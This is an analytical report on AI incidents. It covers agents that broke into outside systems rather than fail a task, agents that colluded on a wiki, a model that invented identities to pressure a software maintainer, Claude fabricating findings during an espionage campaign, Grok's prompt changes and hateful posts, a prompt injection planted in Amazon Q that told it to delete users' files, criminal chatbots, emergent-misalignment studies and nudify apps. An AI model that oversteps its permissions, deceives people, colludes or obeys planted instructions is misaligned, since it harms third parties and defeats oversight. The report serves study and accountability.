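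The order never to give up makes it harder to identify why the Trajectory Labs agents behaved as they did. OpenAI's agents went beyond instructions that ruled out other methods, whereas the Trajectory Labs agents had an order they could not obey honestly, since an honest answer would have meant stopping. Their behaviour may reflect persistence learned in training, obedience to an extreme instruction, or both. Running the same task without the order would help to distinguish these explanations, but the press accounts don't mention such a comparison. Application developers could easily write "never give up" in a prompt, which would leave an agent no acceptable way to fail.

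The company meant well, since it wanted to find out whether the model would misbehave. It says that it never told the agents to break in or impersonate anybody. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, it also admits that it began without Epoch's permission or enough safeguards. Deliberately setting an impossible task is a reasonable test, but it was careless to let the agents try it on somebody else's website, particularly two months after OpenAI's report. Trajectory Labs now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

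Other disclosures suggest that agents can collude or overstep even when a task is possible. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task seems to have been a timed, read-only search for facts on the web. They found a way to write on an old German wiki and used it to pool answers. The researchers who found the posts could not see the agents' reasoning, so they can only guess why the agents did this.

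On 28 September, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press reports that the model had become much better at completing tasks, but that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A test that counts only completed tasks would have shown the improvement but not the unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic disclosed in October that its model Mythos 5 had behaved similarly in a test by the UK AI Security Institute that summer. The model had to retrieve data from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

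Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, caused trouble on a very easy task, which was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in a form there claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

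## A chatbot whose operator changed its instructions

OpenAI's agents tried to break into outside systems far less often when their standing instructions told them to stay within bounds. Instructions can also make a system behave worse. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users of the social network X who tag its account, usually in a public post. Twice in 2025, it began posting offensive material there after a change to its instructions. In May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other things, and in July it praised Hitler.

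### A specification written in English

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains that a chatbot's standing instructions, called the system prompt, take precedence over what the user types. If the system prompt forbids copyrighted content, for example, the model should refuse to draw Mario and Luigi.

The probability that a language model gives a particular reply depends on its trained weights, the conversation so far and the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions. Retraining the model to change its weights is slow and expensive, but editing the system prompt takes minutes and affects every conversation from then on. OpenAI could therefore reduce GPT-4o's flattery with a prompt edit on a Sunday night, before it had begun to restore the old model.

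A system prompt, unlike a reward, doesn't score how well a reply fulfils an instruction such as "be blunt". The model interprets the instruction using what it learned in training, and its interpretation may differ from what the prompt's writer meant. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, said that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

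### May: an instruction that applied everywhere

xAI had already had a smaller problem in February. Users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, and its displayed reasoning mentioned an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump. According to Czopek, an xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, said that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, and that the company had reversed it once users pointed it out.

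Somebody changed the prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok then answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. When one user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate, Grok's reply did not mention baseball and called the genocide claim "highly debated". There is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organised killings of white farmers.

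xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the change had bypassed its code review. xAI published neither the wording nor the person's name. Grok told users that its instructions were to accept the narrative "as real", but chatbots often invent such details, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns.

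If Grok's version is roughly right, the instruction worked badly even for the person who wrote it. It probably wasn't limited to relevant questions, so the model applied it to a question about baseball. It also failed to make Grok endorse the claim consistently, since the baseball reply mentioned that South African courts had called the narrative "imagined".

In the same week, Grok said it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered about six million Jews. xAI did not say whether the same change had caused this, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

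### July: a wanted change and an accidental one

xAI did want Grok to become blunter and less deferential to the press. In June, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. On another occasion Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, WUSF (2025) reports.

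Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. It also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Two months earlier, the prompt had only warned against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media, according to Fortune (2025).

On 8 July, Grok wrote that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in "anti-white" activism, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with it, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the bot that afternoon and apologised three days later. In its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally added obsolete instructions to Grok's prompt. It said it had identified the harmful lines by ablation, which means removing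 parts of a system to see what changes.

The table sets the reported instructions beside what Grok did.

| Date in 2025 | Reported instruction | Source of the wording | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spreads misinformation | Grok's displayed reasoning; an xAI engineer confirmed a change | Left Musk out of answers about misinformation |
| 14 May | Accept "white genocide" as real | Grok's own claim, unconfirmed | Raised the subject in unrelated conversations |
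| 4–6 July | Don't avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims | Prompt published by xAI | Gave more right-wing answers to some political questions |
| 7–8 July | Don't be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct"; reflect the post's tone; reply like a human and be engaging | xAI's statement after the event | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages |

Each of the last three instructions could pass for ordinary style advice. According to xAI, they together led Grok to prioritize engaging the user over its "core values" and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

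A quick test might miss this, as an invented example shows. Suppose hostility is scored from 0 to 10, and a reply's hostility is (1 − m)·1 + m·u, where u is the hostility of the user's post and m is how strongly the bot matches the user's tone. A polite post with u = 1 gets a reply of 1 whatever m is. For a post with u = 8, raising m from 0.2 to 0.9 raises the reply's hostility from 2.4 to 7.3. A tester who asks only polite questions would see no difference between the two settings.

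### Doubts about the explanation

Some evidence supports xAI's account. The private version of Grok reportedly behaved normally while the public bot did not, which suggests that the cause was the public bot's configuration rather than a model both versions shared. One of the added lines, an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", also resembles the May prompt that Fortune describes, so at least part of the added text looks old.

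But the software developer Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending the politically correct doesn't appear in the prompt history xAI had published. xAI uploaded its prompts by hand, so it may have used the line without publishing it. If so, the published record lacked a line that, by xAI's own account, helped cause the incident.

Before xAI gave its explanation, the blogger thezvi argued in *No, Grok, No* that the published "politically incorrect" line could not have caused this by itself, and that nothing similar would have happened to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He suspected that xAI had also retrained the model. He also quotes a commenter who pointed to a larger edit two days earlier, which had removed warnings about X posts and search results. In its statement, xAI answered the first objection by blaming different lines, but it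 didn't address the earlier edit.

In thezvi's account, Grok's claims about "Jewish executives" spreading subversive themes in Hollywood came before its praise of Hitler. If Grok made those claims before 11 p.m. on 7 July, the accidental lines can't have caused them, and one of xAI's deliberate changes becomes a more likely explanation.

On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was too much "garbage" at the level of the foundation model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. However, xAI had just said the cause was independent of the underlying model. Both statements can be partly right, because the system prompt s may trigger a reply while the model's parameters θ determine what the trigger brings out. The reversed reward at OpenAI similarly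 brought out text that GPT-2 could already write.

Outsiders can check the published prompts and their dates, the posts people saved, and how Grok behaves when they run it with an old prompt, but not who made the May change, whether the unpublished July lines were in use, or whether xAI had retrained the model. Even a saved post may mislead, because users can put invisible instructions in their messages to Grok.

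### The employee, the company and the users

xAI said the May change went against the company's wishes. The employee may have meant to do damage, or may have thought the change would help, as in February. Gruber (2025), a technology writer, complained that xAI's passive phrasing left out who had made the change. Musk had promoted the "white genocide" claim himself, which made people suspicious but doesn't show who edited the prompt.

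In July, the company wanted a chatbot that would offend some people, but there is no good evidence that it wanted the bot to praise Hitler. The company disabled the bot and apologised. Two earlier incidents had already shown the company that small edits to Grok's prompt could go badly wrong, so the accident was foreseeable even if nobody intended it.

Musk partly blamed users, writing that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too easily manipulated. Some users were certainly trying to provoke it. The antisemitic remarks about surnames followed posts by a troll account in the name of Cindy Steinberg, which called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". But Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. The company says, in the full statement copied at *Groks instructies*, that it tests Grok's prompt against the range of personas found on X. It therefore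 expected hostile users, and an instruction to match their tone gave them an easy way to misuse the bot.

### What xAI changed, and whether it lasted

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. The July change came through other code that added text to the prompt, so a review of the prompt file alone could have missed it. xAI says it normally tests the whole bot before releasing changes, but it did not say whether the July update skipped those tests or passed them. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asks what checks xAI had actually introduced after May.

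After the July incident, xAI deleted the added lines and tested Grok on simulations of the threads that had triggered the posts. It also announced new monitoring and pre-release procedures but gave few details. Its monitoring in July had been too slow to prevent the damage, since staff noticed the posts in the morning and disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. A simple automatic safeguard would compare the instructions that reach the model with the last approved version and block any difference. This would probably have stopped both changes, if nobody could bypass it as the employee bypassed review in May.

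xAI made further deliberate edits to Grok's prompts. Neumann and colleagues show that it deleted the "politically incorrect" line from one prompt on 9 July and added a milder version on 12 July. On 15 July it added a line telling Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

That last edit dealt with a new problem in Grok 4, released on 9 July. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral joke about the earlier posts and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up Musk's. Its prompt had not told it to, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Publishing a prompt therefore doesn't reveal everything that shapes a chatbot's answers.

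xAI seems to have stopped publishing changes to Grok's prompts. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited xAI with publishing its prompts, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none for their leading models. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed updates to other projects that month, but the prompt collection had last changed on 18 November 2025. Grok's instructions may have stayed the same for almost ten months, but that seems less likely because xAI had published three edits in one week of July 2025. By April 2026, Willison was describing Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its chat products.

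### Measuring a change from outside

The New York Times tested how much the published prompts had altered Grok by asking it 41 political questions under successive versions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer in May but named the left under the 6 July prompt. Without these prompts, its answers were much more neutral.

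According to the Times article quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), more than half of the answers had moved to the right by 11 July, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The prompts clearly mattered, though they didn't push every answer the way Musk wanted. The test could not cover instructions that xAI never published, including the line the company blamed for Grok's behaviour on 8 July.

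A model's output can depend on the placement of information as well as its content. *Position is Power* (Neumann, 2025) tested six commercial models with information about 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and found that the placement affected the output.

Outsiders can detect a hidden change without seeing the prompt. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) tests a method in which an auditor asks a chatbot the same questions repeatedly on two occasions. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists from each occasion, and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers between the two batches many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce batches that differ at least as much as the real ones, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

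With prompts based on Grok 4's real one, the method correctly identified all 37 changed pairs and all 13 unchanged pairs. It also detected nearly every change when the researchers told other models to believe a conspiracy theory without mentioning it. A 5% threshold would produce about 18 false alarms a year in daily tests of an unchanged chatbot, so regular monitoring needs a stricter threshold. The method also doesn't show who made a change or why, and it requires answers from before the change.

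*AISPA* (2026) proposes that independent auditors inspect system prompts and publish whether they pass, while keeping the text confidential to protect trade secrets and security. Such audits could have exposed the unpublished July lines, but only if an auditor had checked every version before it went live, because those lines were in use for just 16 hours.

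## Agents and models given harmful goals on purpose

Grok's praise of Hitler was apparently unintended, but some people have deliberately given AI applications harmful goals. A user can type in such a goal, a seller can build it into a product, and an outsider can plant it in someone else's product.

### From ChaosGPT to espionage

In April 2023, an anonymous YouTuber told an AI agent to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes the agent, ChaosGPT, as a modified version of Auto-GPT running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Auto-GPT was a program that let a language model carry out a long task by writing its own prompts. The YouTuber ran ChaosGPT in a "continuous mode" that came with a warning that it was "potentially dangerous", according to Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants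 To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023).

ChaosGPT researched nuclear weapons, sent tweets and tried unsuccessfully to recruit other AI tools, according to Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture. It achieved none of its goals, though its first video drew more than 119,000 views.

The objective was about as harmful as an objective can be, but GPT-3.5 could do almost nothing to carry it out. It was also probably far worse than what the YouTuber intended, which was apparently to see what would happen.

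Two years later, a more capable agent did real damage in pursuit of a much more modest goal. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

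Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets, and they decided when to move from scouting to attack and which stolen data to keep. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operators worked for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operators for five to twenty minutes. People therefore put in between about 1% and 14% of the combined time, but they made the most important decisions in that time, so Anthropic's phrase "largely executed without human intervention" is more accurate about who did the work than about who controlled it.

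The operators misrepresented their purpose to Claude, so the instructions it received described legitimate work. This was misuse in the strict sense, and someone examining only the model would have missed it.

The account warrants caution for several reasons. Anthropic is its only source, names no victims and publishes no technical traces that outsiders could check against their own records. Anthropic can see only how the group used Claude, so its estimate may leave out work the operators did by other means. It also sells the product it recommends to defenders at the end of the report.

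Some of Anthropic's findings are unflattering to Claude, which makes them more believable. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic also warns that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now mount such attacks. That may be true, but this case doesn't show it, because the group was well resourced and professionally coordinated. Ciancaglini and Sancho, of the security company Trend Micro, make a similar objection in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, arguing that everyday criminals may have neither the same needs nor the technical skill to use AI in this way.

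### Chatbots for criminals

Ordinary criminals can buy chatbots that the sellers designed for harmful use. The best known is WormGPT, which its creator announced on a hacking forum in March 2023 and released that June as an uncensored tool. Simonovich (2025) says in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* that it was built on GPT-J, a fairly small open-source model from 2021. WormGPT closed on 8 August 2023, the day a journalist identified its creator.

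*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied 212 malicious AI services and projects from that year and found eight existing models behind them. It also found that WormGPT had taken in more than $28,000 in two months, or around 250 monthly payments at the advertised price of €109. But the researchers paid for WormGPT and never received access, and other buyers made the same complaint. Some of its income may therefore have come from cheating would-be criminals.

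The name outlived the product, and unrelated sellers have used it ever since. The table shows what researchers found under several of these services.

| Service | Underlying model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | GPT-J | Simonovich |
| BadGPT and XXXGPT (2023) | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Lin and colleagues |
| A WormGPT variant (October 2024) | Mistral AI's Mixtral | Simonovich |
| A WormGPT variant (February 2025) | xAI's Grok | Simonovich |
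| KawaiiGPT (2025) | DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2 | Ciancaglini and Sancho |
| Xanthorox (2025) | Probably one or more mainstream models, such as Google's | Ciancaglini and Sancho |

Simonovich identified the models behind the two later WormGPT variants partly from the variants' descriptions of themselves, which may be no more reliable than Grok's descriptions of its own instructions. The identification of Mixtral is better supported, because that variant's output also included technical details that matched Mixtral's design.

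The sellers tend to claim more. Xanthorox costs $300 a month and supposedly runs on its owner's machines, but Ciancaglini and Sancho found strong signs that it passes requests to commercial models. They found no homegrown criminal models, which makes economic sense because training a competitive one is very expensive. Rapid7, another security company, reached a similar conclusion about most of the market in 2026.

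By contrast, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls WormGPT and KawaiiGPT "purpose-built models". The disagreement mostly disappears if the model and the application are considered separately. The sellers built the applications for crime, adding their own instructions and sometimes extra training, but the underlying models came from companies and researchers with other aims. The same service is therefore harm by design by the seller and misuse of the developer's model, which makes it awkward to classify in incident records.

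It is less clear how much these products help criminals. Lin and colleagues found that some could write working malicious code, but most were poor at making fake websites. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from hacking forums and chat channels. They found that unskilled users got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, and that most people who adopted AI used mainstream products. They also think the role of criminal chatbots as hacking teachers is overstated, because newcomers value the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. AI made more difference in work that was already highly automated, such as running social media bots and manipulating search results, and in some romance scams.

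Ciancaglini and Sancho, however, write that the barrier to entry for criminals "has collapsed". Their claim also covers fake images and voices, where it is much easier to defend because free apps now do what once took skill. For hacking, the forum evidence is more convincing, but it leaves out organised crime and state groups, and it predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

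### The instruction planted in Amazon's assistant

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant that programmers can add to Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), a hacker submitted a change to the assistant's public code on 13 July 2025. Four days later, Amazon released a version containing an instruction from the hacker. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the instruction told the assistant to delete users' files and their resources in Amazon's cloud, and described this as cleaning the system.

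Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the planted code reached users but could not run because it contained a syntax error, a mistake that breaks the rules of the programming language. AWS says the code therefore changed nothing in any customer's systems. The company withdrew the version and released a clean one.

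Users were lucky, because none of Amazon's checks had stopped the code. The hacker had got in through an access credential with overly broad permissions, and the release process then included the change automatically. If the code had run, the damage would have depended on whether the model obeyed and on what each user had allowed it to access. SC Media reports more than 964,000 installations, but this is the total since the extension first appeared, not the number of people who had the faulty version.

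According to *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025), the hacker reportedly wanted to warn users about security flaws. The researchers who made a drug-design program search for poisons also meant to warn people, but they kept the results to themselves, while the hacker's instruction went out to strangers' computers. AWS's account doesn't settle whether the hacker made the syntax error deliberately. If it was deliberate, the episode was a reckless demonstration, and if it was a mistake, the hacker came close to causing the disaster the warning was about.

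### Whether a harmful purpose stays narrow

A model trained to do one harmful thing, such as write malicious software, may not behave normally in other respects. Betley and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Emergent Misalignment*, which Nature later published. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on a small set of examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws.

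Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. This broad effect of narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives two rates of misaligned answers from the original experiment by Betley's team. The rate was about 20% on eight questions that the team chose afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions that it had fixed in advance.

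Betley's team also trained models on secure code and on insecure code with an educational purpose. Neither produced the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The second control is more informative because it shows that insecure code alone is not enough to produce the effect and that the apparent reason for writing it matters.

One explanation is that training changes what kind of assistant the model behaves like. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that it is playing an assistant who wants to harm users. Suppose also that a malicious assistant would slip a security flaw into its code 50% of the time, and a well-meaning one 5% of the time. Each flawed training example then multiplies the odds by 10. After three examples they are 1,000 to 99, or a probability of about 91%. If the user asked for the flaw in order to teach a class, both assistants would supply it, so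 the odds would not change.

A real model doesn't do this calculation. After thousands of examples, the calculation would predict near-certain malice, not a rate of 6% or 20%. The example only shows why a stated purpose can make so much difference.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related experiment that involved no extra training. The researchers put harmful financial or sports advice in a model's prompt, then asked it 64 other questions. When the advice appeared as example answers, 32.4% of the model's scored answers were misaligned in the financial test and 33.8% in the sports test. When the same text appeared as documents, the rates were 0.7% and 1.0%. Reading harmful advice evidently had much less effect on the model than seeing it presented as the way an assistant answers.

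Other researchers, including a team at OpenAI, have looked inside models and propose that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" that was already there. This fits the first explanation quite well, since the training examples could bring out that persona. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* puts more weight on the erosion of earlier safety training. Erosion alone should also have made GPT-4o more willing to help with harmful requests. The model did become more likely to volunteer harmful ideas, but when Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, it still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the version trained on secure code.

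The effect resembles goal misgeneralization, because the goals "write insecure code" and "harm the user" both fit the training examples. A criminal who fine-tuned a model on malicious code could end up with an assistant that also gave the criminal dangerous advice.

### How far the finding holds

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the main result. Their GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to the original eight questions 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the version trained on secure code. They also tested 12 open models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and trained nearly all of them twice with different random starting points. Only two large models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect both times. Three others showed it once.

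The researchers blame the misalignment on overtraining, which means continuing to train after the model has learned its task. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the task by step 8 of 40, before it showed any significant misalignment. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping in time kept an average of 93% of the task performance. OpenAI doesn't let customers stop GPT-4o's training partway, so the researchers slowed its learning instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

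Their title is still too strong. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of the task performance. Many of the test questions concern safety and harm, which are closer to medical advice than to code, so some of this misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself rather than a spread to new areas. Their test for a safe stopping point is also generous. They chose the latest point at which the difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant, and such a test can easily miss a small difference.

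The choice of the eight questions also affects the results. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, an AI judge scored answers for alignment from 0 to 100. When asked for a wish, the insecure-code model averaged 65.9 and the secure-code model 98.0. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the averages were 91.4 and 93.5. A test with more questions like the first would show a much bigger effect for the same model. Rates also depend on which AI model judges the answers and on the score below which an answer counts as misaligned, usually 30.

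*Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, shows why a misalignment rate also needs a comparison. The researchers fine-tuned models on two datasets without malicious content, one expressing scatological preferences. On the same eight questions, 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers were misaligned. Another team had reported 4.01% for a model trained on insecure code. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that malicious examples caused the misalignment. The GPT-4o result is stronger evidence, because the secure-code version of the same model had a rate of only 0.2%.

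Domingues and colleagues built a more demanding test, with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. It leaves out questions close to the training subject, so offers to write malware don't count toward the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code. They compared each model with itself before fine-tuning and, in nearly every case, with a control trained on the same prompts but with good answers. The controls barely changed. Models with almost the same overall rate of misbehaviour often misbehaved in quite different ways. However, the researchers trained each model only once per dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that a second run can give different results.

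These findings also matter to developers with harmless aims. Schreiber and Goldstein imagine a model that produces convincing but wrong medical advice for testing students. The result of the educational control suggests that stating this purpose in the training data may help. A related technique, inoculation prompting, cut the rate of the behaviour in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but certain prompts could bring much of it back.

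### What decides the danger besides the goal

The expected harm from a malicious goal depends on how many people try to carry it out, what share of them can get a system that will help, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. These quantities multiply, so the expected harm is small if any one of them is close to zero. ChaosGPT was not capable enough to succeed, and the malicious instruction in Amazon's assistant reached many machines but could not run on any of them.

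Many unskilled attackers can cause more intrusions than one skilled group. Suppose a professional group attacks 30 organisations and gets into 10% of them, or three. If 1,000 amateurs each attack 30 organisations and succeed 0.1% of the time, they cause 30 intrusions. Anthropic's case is worrying mainly if many others can repeat it. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, tags a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026 with 37 labels of the kind it gave the espionage group. That indicates more activity, or more searching for it, but the labels don't measure how much harm anyone did.

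Model providers have the most direct control over who can access their models. Some malicious programs request new code from a commercial AI model while they run, and the provider can disable them by cancelling the account they use. Criminal chatbots that depend on commercial models have the same weakness. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging evidence that providers' safeguards limit criminals. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, but according to Ciancaglini and Sancho, the uncensored models available for download are weaker than the commercial model they believe Xanthorox uses.

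The spies needed enough expertise to notice when Claude had made something up. If models become more reliable, their users will need less expertise, and more people will be able to do what this group did.

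## Applications that undress people in photographs, and the laws against them

"Nudify" applications turn a user's photograph of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. Their purpose is plainer than that of criminal chatbots, whose sellers can at least claim that they are for security research. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), the CSET study of incident records, classes nudify applications as harm by design, meaning that the developer built the system for a harmful task or for harmful uses. The system can hurt someone without a bug or a badly chosen proxy, because the convincing fake that the user ordered is what injures the person in the picture.

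The sellers' usual defence is consent. According to Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, the main safeguard on the largest sites seems to be a checkbox or pop-up in which users confirm that the person in the photograph has agreed. Sellers can then blame every abusive image on a customer who lied. A business that really served consenting adults would have to ask the people depicted, but they never see the checkbox, and the site has no evident way to verify the user's answer.

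Like the criminal chatbots, some of these sites run on other people's models. At least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as an openly downloadable one from Alibaba. Alibaba did not release that model for this purpose.

### Scale, victims and income

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, mapped 181 nudify sites. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the sites drew an average of more than 40 million unique visitors a month, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). Mantzarlis reports that the ten most popular sites received more than 38 million visits in October 2026, 6.3 million of them from the EU. These figures don't show a trend, because one visitor can make many visits and the lists of sites differ.

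Euronews (2026) reports 705 million downloads of "deepfake porn apps" worldwide. That figure calls for more caution because it is given without a source, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the app to undress somebody. Apple's and Google's stores have certainly carried such apps, though. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of how internet forums sustain the trade, cites investigations that found over 100 of them there.

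Most victims are women and girls, and they are increasingly people the user knows. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from the forum 4chan and found that 55.8% of the people targeted were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Some of this difference may arise because the earlier studies covered dedicated websites and collections of downloadable models, where a model of a famous actress has far more potential users than a model of a classmate.

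A few people produced much of this material. The most prolific made 780 items, about 3% of the total. Such producers also taught newcomers, but the applications make that teaching unnecessary. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) notes that someone without technical skill can turn a yearbook photo or a social media post into a fake nude within minutes.

The sites make money by giving away a few images and charging for more. They need help from ordinary companies to do this, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* maps who provides it, from the makers of training datasets and models to search engines, app stores, advertising platforms, hosting firms and payment processors. Krone's *KI-Deepfakes* reports that the German think tank Agora found all ten of the largest sites using Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages. Eight let users log in with a Google account, and at least five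 took payment through Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut. The card networks are harder for a site to replace than a web address.

### Grok's image tool

Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced so many sexualised images of real people that it drew far more public attention than the nudify sites had. xAI had already given it a "spicy" setting for sexual content. In late December 2025, X added a feature that let users edit posted images, according to EUobserver's *Grok's illegal online content*. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the surge began on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and that X restricted the feature on 8 January. Between those dates, people asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and it often complied in public.

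The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, about 65% of all the images it made in that period. CCDH estimated that 23,000 of the sexualised images depicted minors.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse were generated. That claim is firmer than the evidence, though a much lower figure would still be appalling. The number is an estimate that could be too high or too low, and a sexualised image of a child may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

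X and Musk treated the episode mainly as misuse. Early in January, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This view is partly right, because every image began with a user's request, many users plainly meant to humiliate the woman they chose, and xAI's own rules prohibited pornographic depictions of real people.

A developer can be at fault even when users misuse its tool. The nudify trade had existed for years by late 2025, so it was easy to foresee that some people would use a tool that edits strangers' photographs to undress them. Guido Noto La Diega, a professor of technology law, told EUobserver that releasing a feature which "predictably sexualises minors" is a failure to manage systemic risk under EU law. OpenAI and Google already had filters, though imperfect ones, to block requests to show a real person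 naked, so xAI could have tried to do the same.

Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, which suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports to the EU, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Plaintiffs in a lawsuit claim that xAI omitted industry-standard safeguards. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value.

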